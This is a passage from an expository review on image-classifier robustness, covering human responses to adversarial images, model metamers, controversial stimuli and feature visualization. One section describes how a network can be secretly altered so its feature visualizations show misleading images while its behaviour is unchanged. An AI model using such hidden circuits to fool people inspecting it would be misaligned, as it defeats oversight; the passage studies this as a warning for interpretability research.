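Generative classifiers don't always do better than discriminative ones. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested both on synthetic data in which each example had a true feature with mean $\pm 1$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a shortcut that agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time, and many noise features. Linear discriminant analysis, a generative classifier, ignored the shortcut almost completely when $\sigma$ was 0.15. When $\sigma$ was 0.6, it did worse than a discriminative classifier on both in-distribution and shifted data.

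The method weights each independent feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its within-class variance. If the shortcut takes the values $\pm 1$, its weight is $1.6/0.36 \approx 4.4$. The true feature's weight is $2/0.15^2 \approx 89$ in the first case and $2/0.6^2 \approx 5.6$ in the second. A generative classifier of this kind gives more weight to features that vary less within a class. This helps when the true feature is the consistent one, but in the Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues, it also gives large weights to faint, fragile patterns.

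### Does the benefit come from denoising?

Diffusion classifiers also resemble people in some respects. Chen, Inouye and Gao credit Jaini, Clark and Geirhos with finding that these classifiers have a human-like shape bias (they rely more on an object's outline than on its texture) and that their errors tend to agree with people's. Li, Kumar and Pathak caution that such results may come from pretraining on extra data, or from a diffusion-specific resilience to altered images.

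Chen, Inouye and Gao looked for the same benefits in a generative classifier that doesn't use denoising. Their visual autoregressive model (VAR) represents an image as a sequence of discrete codes, from coarse to fine, and predicts each stage from the earlier ones. The table gives accuracy on about 100 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong, so ResNet-50's score on it is low by design.

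| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 91.9% | 45.5% | 2.0% |
| ViT-L/32 (discriminative) | 91.9% | 55.2% | 14.4% |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 53.7% | 16.2% |
| Improved VAR classifier | 89.3% | 34.0% | 10.0% |

The diffusion classifier did well on sketches but the VAR classifier did not, so Chen, Inouye and Gao attribute the robustness to training on noisy images. A discriminative vision transformer did about as well as the diffusion classifier. The diffusion classifier needed roughly 100,000 times as much computation per image as the ResNet-50.

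They also found other evidence that noise matters. Adding slight random noise to the VAR model's internal description of a picture changed 69 per cent of its codes and noticeably altered the likelihood, although the reconstructed picture looked almost the same. Generative training had evidently not made the likelihood stable under changes that people can barely see. Averaging over several noisy versions raised the basic VAR classifier's accuracy from 83.3 to 88.3 per cent on photographs and from 36.0 to 40.4 per cent on sketches.

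Denoising can't explain the result on CivilComments, though, because that classifier predicts text one token at a time, with no added noise. Ignoring a misleading correlation is a different task from recognising a sketch, and the generative objective may help with it even if denoising is what helps with sketches.

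## Whether people respond to the same images

If people respond to a perturbed or meaningless image as a network does, it is hard to call the network's response a mere artifact of its training. If people don't respond that way, the network's response isn't necessarily an artifact, since the change may just be too faint for people to see. Researchers have tested people on many of the images that fool networks, and on new images made to compare people with networks. People share some of the networks' responses, but usually much more weakly.

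### Perturbed photographs at a glance

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make perturbations that would transfer from networks to people. They computed each perturbation against ten ImageNet networks at once, because perturbations that fool many networks are more likely to fool another. They gave each network an extra input layer that blurs a picture toward its edges, roughly as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't depend on detail people can't see. Pixel values could change by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps, a visible change and four times the common limit for small photographs.

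Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that interrupts the brain's processing of the image. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The attack perturbed each photograph towards the wrong class. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation had the same size and texture, but it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images.

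People made more mistakes with the adversarial pictures than with the controls. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, and borderline for spiders and snakes. Most people, but not all, were less accurate on the adversarial pictures (22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage, and 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes). *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, so it probably reports the same data and is not a replication. It reports that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval).

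A perturbation could cause mistakes just by making a picture harder to see. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also used pictures for which neither answer was correct, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. If the perturbation only degraded the picture, people would choose "dog" half the time. In all three groups of images, people chose the attack's target class significantly more often than chance. The bias was significant when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

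People given unlimited time generally still named the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain's feedback connections, which take time to act, may make people robust. But they point out that people with plenty of time could still have weaknesses that an attack computed on networks without feedback wouldn't find.

### Small perturbations with unlimited time

Some of the effect at brief exposures may also arise because perturbations of 32 brightness steps hide parts of the object. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with no time limit, people still made more errors on adversarial pictures than on the controls, 13.5 per cent compared with 8.9 per cent.

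To avoid this problem, they showed people two slightly different versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a given class. People could look for as long as they liked. Both versions show the same object, so recognising it doesn't help people choose. The most any pixel value could change was 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. People who guessed would agree with the networks 50 per cent of the time.

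| The two versions of the photograph | Participants | Choices matching the networks, above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards its own class, and away from it | 389 | 3–5 points |
| Perturbed towards another class, and the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5–7 points |
| Perturbed towards two different wrong classes | 389 | 5–7 points |

The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals. The comparison between two wrong classes is the most convincing, although it meant asking people odd questions, such as which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. People answered differently about the same pair of pictures depending on the class in the question, so they can't simply have been choosing the sharper or less distorted one.

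The bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was already reliable at two brightness steps. At that size, in the comparison between two wrong classes, people chose the expected picture 52 per cent of the time, while a network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3 per cent of the time. If a perturbation decides the answer on a share $q$ of trials and the rest are guesses, the expected picture is chosen with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{q}{2}$. That makes $q$ about 4 per cent for people and 71 per cent for the network. Inattentive participants would account for some of the gap, but surely not most of it.

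These results support the view that perturbations contain predictive patterns, and suggest that these patterns mean something to people. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the bias to subtle statistical regularities in natural images that affect both people and networks. But the task removes every other reason to prefer one picture, so it can't show that people rely on these patterns when they recognise a cat in daily life. The network also only weakly predicted how the bias varied from image to image, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.29.

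### Guessing a network's label for a fooling image

Nguyen and colleagues described some of their fooling images as unrecognisable to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people could still work out which label a network had given. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. In one version, they asked only "What is this?"

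Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and calculated how often the average participant agreed with it. "CPPN images" are the regular patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved.

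| Images and choice | Participants | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN images, network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| CPPN images, network's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| CPPN images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 161 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CPPN images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
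| Static, match a label to one of eight images | 167 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits, choose among nine other digits | 164 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in a corner | 195 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects with an adversarial texture | 368 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ widely when there are many labels. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing at random matches the network once on average, so two matches are enough to count as above chance. Half the people with exactly one match were also counted. By this rule, 45 per cent of random guessers would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with it on half the images or more.

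Agreement was also concentrated in certain images, such as the "chain-link fence", which did look like a fence. For 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using simple cues such as colour to rule out unlikely labels. To test this, they showed 200 people ten of the images with four labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, agreement averaged 49.8 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. It fell to 28.5 per cent when the researchers chose wrong labels that shared a visible feature with the image. For an image with a glowing orange curve, for example, the network's label was "volcano" and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had been more than 99 per cent confident in its label when choosing among all 1,000 classes.

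People could have seen something relevant and still scored near chance, because the researchers chose incorrect labels that were tempting. The network labels an orange curve a volcano, while people can see the resemblance but don't consider it enough to identify one. In the network's defence, Zhou and Firestone point out that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one, but a classifier has to pick whichever of its labels fits best.

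Some fooling images gave people no usable cue. Dujmović and colleagues computed new static-like images that AlexNet or ResNet-18 labelled confidently, and asked people which of three images matched a class. People agreed with the network only at chance overall, and agreement was not reliably above chance for any single image. People were also at chance on the static that Nguyen and colleagues evolved to fool a digit classifier.

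When people chose among plausible labels for 20 images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed, they picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance. An image can therefore fool many networks by exploiting something they share with one another but not with people. These networks were all convolutional and trained on the same photographs, so their agreement is weak evidence that a feature is meaningful.

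### Images a network can't tell apart

A network can also fail in the opposite way to an adversarial example, by ignoring a change that people find obvious. Vision scientists study such failures with metamers, which are physically different stimuli that a system treats as the same. In colour vision, for example, two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because the eye has only three types of colour sensor (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025, *MAME*).

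Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied this idea to image networks. Take a photograph $x$ and a layer $l$, and let $f_l(x)$ be the layer's activations. Starting from noise, gradient descent on the pixels looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

If the match is exact, every later layer also computes the same values for both images, so the network gives them the same label. The search does not require $x'$ to look like the photograph. If people recognise the object in $x'$ anyway, the layer has probably kept the information they need.

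According to the summary in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), recognition dropped sharply for metamers made from later layers, and people often couldn't recognise them, whether the network was trained with or without labels. Metamers from robust models were much easier to recognise. People also tended to recognise the same metamers that other networks recognised, so much of the mismatch was specific to individual networks.

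Lukas and colleagues tested this by making one metamer for several networks at once, switching between them every few steps. Metamers from a single network's late layers were again unrecognisable, as were those from a set of ordinary vision transformers, but those from a set of four ordinary convolutional networks were recognisable. Networks scored the images, with no human participants, so the results depend on the assumption that network and human recognition are correlated here as well.

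The advantage of robust models may not extend to every kind of invariance. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images that differ as much as possible from a reference image in one layer while barely changing the response of a chosen output unit, using an image generator to keep the results fairly natural. Twenty-five people then sorted the images into 12 classes. Overall, they found the images from a robust ResNet-50 easier to classify than those from an ordinary one. But as the search moved to deeper layers, the robust network's images became harder to interpret and the ordinary network's became easier, so the robust network's advantage shrank. Adversarial training seems to bring a network's response to pixel changes closer to people's without doing the same for changes in more abstract properties, such as pose.

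The comparison also depends on what counts as "the same" for a person. Two images can count as the same if the person names the same object in both or, more strictly, if the person can't see any difference between them. Kamao and colleagues used the stricter test. They changed photographs along directions taken from different layers of a robust ResNet-50, and adjusted the changes to each participant's answers. People were less sensitive to changes based on early layers than to those based on late ones. The researchers interpret this as a worse match in early processing, so the depth at which a network better matches people can depend on the test.

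### Images built to divide two networks

Two models of human vision may agree on every ordinary photograph, so photographs can't show which is better. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, proposed synthesising images on which two models confidently disagree and using people's judgements to decide between the models. They did this for digits and for CIFAR-10's classes by adjusting pixels directly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that when an ordinary network disagreed with a robust one, people tended to agree with the robust one. When two robust networks disagreed, the images were often unrecognisable. Such images can show that a network detects a class where people see none, but they can't show where people place the boundary between two real classes.

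Reznik and colleagues therefore searched only among pictures that BigGAN, a network trained to generate ImageNet-like photographs, can produce. They took four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, whose robust accuracy ranged from 42 to 62 per cent at a limit of 4/255. For each pair of classifiers $f$ and $g$ and each pair of classes $A$ and $B$, an evolutionary algorithm adjusted the generator's input to minimise

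$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x)$$

This is small only when one classifier is confident that the picture shows, say, a lion and the other is confident that it shows a race car. The result was 1,008 pictures with object-like forms, some of them strange. Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, and ten people judged each picture. They chose between the two classes with no time limit and rated their confidence.

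On pictures made so that two classifiers would disagree, each of the four classifiers predicted people's choices 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The majority vote of the other nine participants predicted a person's choices 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. Even when people said they were certain, the classifiers predicted their choices at most 52.6 per cent of the time.

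These figures are so close to chance partly because of the experiment's design. On every picture, the two classifiers being compared give opposite answers and a person chooses between those answers, so the person always agrees with exactly one classifier. Average agreement across all four classifiers therefore has to be about 50 per cent, whatever people answer. A classifier that shared people's category boundaries would still have scored well above the others. In simulations where one of the classifiers determined the human answers, that classifier scored 85.5 to 87.9 per cent. The informative result is therefore that no classifier scored well above the others with real people.

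Classifiers that the search didn't target give a better measure of how much robust models and people have in common. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models on all the pictures:

| Comparison on the same pictures | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Two participants | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 models and a participant | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 models | 67.2% |

A model agreed with a person 17.3 percentage points more often than the 50 per cent expected by chance, a little over half the 31.3-point margin for another person. This is substantial agreement, but a participant who answered like one of these models would still seem very unusual. The pictures were also chosen to be difficult, because the search kept only those on which two robust models disagreed. Agreement would be much higher on ordinary photographs of lions and race cars.

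All four targeted classifiers were trained against L-infinity attacks of 4/255, so they may not represent every kind of robust model. Kamao and colleagues chose a ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks because Feather and colleagues had found that its metamers matched human perception best. It remains to be tested whether classifiers like that would do better on controversial pictures.

### Steering people and neurons with robust models

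These mismatches seem hard to reconcile with experiments in which robust models predict which image changes will alter what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and precise modulation of human percepts via robustified ANNs*, used robust networks to compute small image changes that disrupt human object recognition. Tausani and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which such changes improved recognition instead.

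The same approach works on neurons. Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Yuan and colleagues, who trained a network to imitate face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to make human faces more monkey-like. Both people and monkeys responded as predicted, though the changes were easy to see. Reznik and colleagues cite two more studies. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used image changes to alter activity in high-level visual areas of the primate brain, and Prince, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that adversarially trained models gave stronger control over neurons than ordinary models did. An attack that relied only on accidents of a network's weights should have no such effect on a brain.

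Both sets of results are possible if a network shares some, but not all, of its features with people. Suppose a person decides between "dog" and "cat" by the score $s \cdot x$, and two networks use $(s + p_1) \cdot x$ and $(s + p_2) \cdot x$. All three share the direction $s$, and each network also uses a direction of its own. Let $s$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors.

To steer the person, an experimenter follows the gradient of one network, which is $s + p_1$. A step of length 1 in that direction raises the network's score by $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ and the person's by about 0.71. The person's score rises only because of the part of the step along $s$, since the part along $p_1$, which makes up half of the squared length, has no effect on the person.

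To divide the two networks, the experimenter instead follows the difference between their gradients:

$$(s + p_1) - (s + p_2) = p_1 - p_2$$

The shared direction cancels, so a step of length 1 now raises one network's score by 0.71, lowers the other's by 0.71 and leaves the person's unchanged. So the search for controversial pictures removes exactly the part of each network that predicts people, provided both have it.

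A third network with the score $(s + p_3) \cdot x$, where $p_3$ is at right angles to the other directions, is also unaffected, but its answer still depends partly on $s$. If images vary equally along $s$ and $p_3$, it gives the same answer as the person 75 per cent of the time. Reznik and colleagues found the same pattern: the targeted classifiers agreed with people at chance level, while the others agreed with people more often than chance but less often than people agreed with each other. Real networks aren't linear, and the shared part probably differs from one network to another, but the example shows why successful steering can't establish that two systems have the same decision boundaries.

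It may also explain why perturbations from ordinary networks affect people so weakly. If the shared part is small relative to the part specific to networks, most of a perturbation goes in directions to which people don't respond. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on directions in which tiny changes matter, which may give the shared part a larger role. But it constrains the network only close to photographs, and Reznik and colleagues didn't restrict their pictures to that region. They suggest that generative objectives could constrain networks farther from photographs, although nobody has yet tested this on pictures like theirs at ImageNet's scale.

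### What equal accuracy leaves open

Two systems can label photographs equally well without representing what is in them the same way. A dog's outline and its fur nearly always occur together, so one system could rely on the outline and another on the fur, and both would label almost every photograph correctly. Metamers show how much a network can differ from people. A network can classify a photograph correctly even though its late layers respond almost identically to the photograph and to an image that people can't recognise.

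Veerabadran and colleagues found a difference of this kind between two networks with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, a convolutional network (86.3 per cent) and a transformer (86.6 per cent). They used each network to make a version of each photograph, perturbed both versions towards the same wrong class, and asked 396 people which looked more like that class. People chose the transformer's version clearly more often. Its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and the transformer relied somewhat more on shape than the convolutional network did.

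Reznik and colleagues tested 17 robust models and found that neither accuracy on clean photographs nor accuracy under attack was reliably related to how often a model agreed with people. With only 17 models, they could have missed a moderate relationship, but they found no sign that the most robust models were the most human-like.

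## What images synthesised to excite a unit reveal

Feature visualization tries to show what a single unit inside a network responds to by synthesising an image that strongly activates it. The unit may be one neuron or a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in the image. The method uses the same gradient ascent that produced some of Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, but it maximises the unit's activation instead of a class probability. The resulting image may therefore show what the unit detects in photographs, or, like those fooling images, it may be an input that no camera would produce.

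### Gradient ascent on one unit

Let $s(x)$ be the unit's activation on image $x$. Feature visualization looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[s(x) - \lambda R(x)\right]$$

where $R(x)$ is a penalty on unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The search usually starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step along the gradient of this expression.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, prefer to visualise a class by maximising its logit rather than its probability, because a search can raise the probability by making the other classes less likely. For example, with logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck, lowering the last two by 5 raises the probability of "cat" from 94.6 to 99.96 per cent without adding any evidence for a cat. Olah and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that the softmax makes the search harder.

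Without a penalty, the search produces noise and fine repetitive patterns, which Olah and colleagues think are closely related to adversarial examples. They suspect that pooling and strided convolutions, which shrink the image inside the network, partly cause these patterns by leaving checkerboard patterns in the gradient. A long search also brings out some of what the unit detects in photographs, but the fine patterns still dominate.

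A linear unit shows how a pattern that barely affects a unit's activation on photographs can dominate an image synthesised to excite it. Suppose the unit computes $a + 10b$, where $a$ is the strength of a coarse pattern and $b$ the strength of a fine one. Photographs have much less power at high frequencies, so let $a$ vary between photographs with a standard deviation of 1 and $b$ with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the two vary independently, the fine pattern causes only about 1 per cent of the variance in the unit's activation. But gradient ascent moves ten times as far along $b$ as along $a$, so the fine pattern makes up 99 per cent of the squared length of the change to the image.

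### Priors that keep the picture natural

A prior is any assumption about what images should look like. One common kind penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken genuine edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, reduces this problem slightly.

Another method is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each optimisation step. This favours large shapes, which still activate the unit after moving a few pixels, over fine patterns that activate it only at one exact alignment.

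The Fourier parametrisation describes the image as a sum of waves and rescales them so that every frequency has equal energy. In the example, this means writing $b = 0.01b'$ and searching over $a$ and $b'$. The gradient for $b'$ is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and a step of 0.1 in $b'$ changes $b$ by only 0.001, while $a$ still changes by 1. The picture now consists almost entirely of the coarse pattern, although the unit is the same. The results differ because each search follows the steepest direction under a different measure of distance. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the rescaling only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. They combined the rescaling with random shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and size changes of up to 5 per cent.

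Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, searched in Fourier space for images that excite units in three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The images for all four networks showed red-and-black spots for "ladybug" and orange-and-black wings for "monarch butterfly", though the transformer's were more diffuse. They claim that working with frequencies suppresses fine noise by itself, but their printed algorithm doesn't rescale the frequencies. Without rescaling, a Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, apart from a constant factor, so plain gradient ascent would follow the same path as it does with pixels. The cleaner images must come from the random shifts and rotations of the image, or from a rescaling step missing from the printed algorithm.

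The strongest synthetic prior is a generator network. The search changes only the generator's input code, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. This gives the most photorealistic results, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts of the image come from the network under study and which from the prior. An even stricter method is to search a dataset for the photographs that activate the unit most.

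### Which picture is more faithful?

The argument for priors is that people usually want to know how a network handles real images, and a noisy picture shows behaviour that the unit never exhibits in use. But a prior can also hide what the network responds to. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) warn in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that regularising the picture afterwards may suppress useful features that the network represents. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ask in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* whether the features a network is really sensitive to might be imperceptible, as adversarial examples seem to suggest.

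The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues strengthens this objection because it showed that perturbations that look like noise can contain patterns that help classify clean photographs. If unregularised images contain such patterns too, they represent the function the network learned more accurately than regularised images, which show only the part people recognise.

I think each picture is useful for a different question. In the linear example, the noisy picture shows that the unit is ten times as sensitive to $b$ as to $a$, which matters to anyone who expects an attack. It is misleading about photographs, where $b$ hardly varies. The smooth picture is better for predicting which photographs activate the unit, but it hides a sensitivity that an attacker could use. Neither picture shows how much each pattern contributes in photographs, so you have to measure that on photographs.

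From photographs alone, it is hard to tell which of several things that occur together activates a unit. Olah and colleagues argue that synthesis can isolate the cause. For one unit, a single synthetic image suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads. When they synthesised several images and added a term rewarding differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded to fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, and a single image can miss much of this range.

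### Do the pictures help people predict a unit's response?

If a visualization explains a unit, people who see it should be able to predict how the unit responds to new photographs. Borowski and colleagues tested this on GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1. Ten people saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, either all synthetic or all natural. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly.

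In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether 323 online participants could tell how changing an image affects a unit's activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

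| Images shown as a guide | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Natural | 92% | 66–67% |

Synthetic images clearly helped people choose between photographs, but natural images helped more. People who answered correctly were also about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images. In a second experiment, 23 people answered correctly 72 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 91 per cent with natural ones. Natural images still helped more for channels that researchers had picked because their visualizations looked easy to interpret.

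Photographs may seem to have an unfair advantage over synthesised images as guides when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain responses to natural inputs. The advantage could still come from features that tend to appear together. If every guide shows a bird, a person can choose the test photograph of a bird without knowing whether the unit responds to the beak or the feathers.

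The covered copies remove that shortcut, because both show the same bird. With these copies, natural images lost their advantage, but synthetic images didn't gain one, although separating causes from correlations is supposed to be their strength. People could also reach 63 per cent without any guide by choosing the copy that left the main object more visible.

This is good evidence against a large benefit, but the test may be too hard to reveal a small one. The two researchers who designed it scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. A square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters, and people tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation.

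### Networks altered to show any picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. Suppose unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. They trained a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images from a feature visualization search, including the early noisy ones. The new unit $A$ in effect computes

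$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E))$$

where $k$ is larger than any activation. On a photograph, $E = 1$, so the first term is zero and $A = F$. During the search, $E = 0$ and $A = D$. The unit therefore responds to feathers in use, but its visualization shows a doughnut.

Copies of this circuit gave every class unit in Inception V1 the visualization of a different class, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. Replacing the doughnut unit with a suitable filter made the visualization show the Mona Lisa.

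Their other method, which needs no classifier, added an extra unit to each of the 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 and set its threshold so high that photographs left it at zero. Feature visualisation pushed the activation far enough to switch the extra units on, and all 512 visualisations became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy did not change. The method works because feature visualisation normally reaches activations well above those that photographs produce, so even an unaltered unit is visualised outside its usual range.

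Nobody deliberately inserts such circuits during ordinary training, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unaltered Inception V1. They compared the activations in each layer for a photograph and a visualization of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a visualization of "cat" was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza was.

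They conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. The result is a serious warning, but that conclusion may be too strong. The comparison covers a layer's whole response, including its response to backgrounds and lighting, which a useful picture could leave out. A line drawing of a cat might also score poorly in many layers and still show what a cat looks like. Running the same check on drawings would show how much of the gap is specific to synthetic images. The check also covered only class units, and many researchers use feature visualization mainly for units in earlier layers.

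The paper's theorems concern a more basic limit. Suppose you know exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest activation, and what those activations are. For a picture with two pixels, let the unit compute

$$f(x) = c\,x_1 + (1-c)\,x_2$$

with $c$ between 0 and 1. The highest activation is always 1, for two white pixels, and the lowest is always 0, for two black ones. For one white and one black pixel, the activation is $c$, which could be anything in between. Guessing one half can be wrong by almost one half, and no rule based only on the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error.

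Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for neural networks in general, including trained ones. Knowing the extremes doesn't even guarantee that you can tell whether another image's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest. These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that visualizations are useless for the units that training usually produces. The 82 per cent accuracy in Borowski and colleagues' experiment shows that people learn something from the visualizations. But a visualization can't confirm a hypothesis about a unit on its own, and Geirhos and colleagues sensibly recommend using visualizations for exploration and alongside photographs.

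### Robust models give recognisable pictures without a prior

Engstrom and colleagues moved the prior from the search into the training. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, using the activations $R(x)$ in the last layer before the logits. To test what those activations capture, they started from one photograph, $x_1$, and searched for a change that matches the activations of another, $x_2$:

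$$\min_\delta \|R(x_1 + \delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

This is the same kind of search that produces metamers. With an ordinary network, the resulting image often still looked like $x_1$, although the activations it produced nearly matched those of $x_2$. With a robust model, the image looked like $x_2$, even when the targets were photographs of objects outside the training classes or structured random patterns. The image had to change by much more than the perturbations used in training before the robust model's activations closely matched the target.

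Maximising single units in the ordinary network, without any penalty, blur or jitter, produced images that looked meaningless or contained patterns that were hard to make out. The same procedure on the robust model produced recognisable features, which stayed the same whether the search began from noise or from different photographs. These features also appeared in the test photographs that activated those units most.

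Both networks had the same architecture and went through the same search, so neither the architecture nor the search can fully explain the noise. The difference must come from what the networks learned. The two-direction example of Ilyas and colleagues suggests how. In that example, gradient ascent on the ordinary classifier produces a picture made almost entirely of the fragile pattern. After adversarial training, the sturdier pattern makes up 89 per cent of the picture's squared length. A linear classifier applies the same weights to every input, so training it on small perturbations of photographs also changes what a search from static finds.

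Adversarial training could have removed predictive patterns that people can't see, or sensitivities that never helped the network. The pictures would become clearer in both cases, so their clarity doesn't settle which explanation of adversarial examples is right.

The method also explains only the robust model. It is usually less accurate on clean photographs than an ordinary network and may rely on different features, so its pictures can't be used in place of the ordinary network's. A robust model can also produce recognisable pictures and still differ greatly from people, as Reznik and colleagues found when they asked people to judge images on which robust models disagreed.

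### Matching the activations of real photographs

Recent methods try to get clearer pictures from ordinary networks. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in several layers resemble those of reference images, instead of maximising the activation. The references for a class are photographs of that class, and those for an inner unit are the image patches that activate it most.

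VITAL compares how often each level of activation occurs in a channel, regardless of where it occurs. Suppose a channel has activations of 3, 9 and 1 at three positions in the synthetic image, and the reference values are 2, 4 and 6. Pairing them in order of size gives the synthetic values targets of 4, 6 and 2. The loss is the average squared difference:

$$\frac{(3-4)^2 + (9-6)^2 + (1-2)^2}{3} \approx 3.7$$

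The method discourages repetitive patterns because they produce too many high activations. For inner units, it also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so that grass behind a bird doesn't end up in the visualization of a beak.

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion, testing whether the network under study, and a separate CLIP model, gave each class visualization the intended label. MACO fixes the strength of each frequency at its value in a typical image and searches only over how the waves line up. DeepInversion, like VITAL, uses statistics of the network's features.

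| Images | ResNet-50's own label | CLIP's label, images for ResNet-50 | CLIP's label, images for the transformer ViT-L/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | not given | 69.1% | 65.8% |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 10.3% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | not given |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 56.0% |

ResNet-50 itself gave the intended label to fewer than a third of the Fourier and MACO images. A search can raise one class's logit and still leave another class's logit higher. In a study with 58 people, participants also rated VITAL's images higher than the alternatives, and their own descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the correct class.

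These results show that VITAL makes recognisable pictures, but not that the pictures show what the network relies on. The search is designed to reproduce the activations of real dogs, so it is less surprising that the result looks like a dog. If the network identified a class mainly by its usual background, the class picture could still contain the object as long as some layer represented it. The relevance weights should help, but they are only as reliable as the attribution method that produces them. A useful test would be to run VITAL on a network known to depend on a shortcut and see whether the pictures reveal it.

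### Sampling from a tilted distribution

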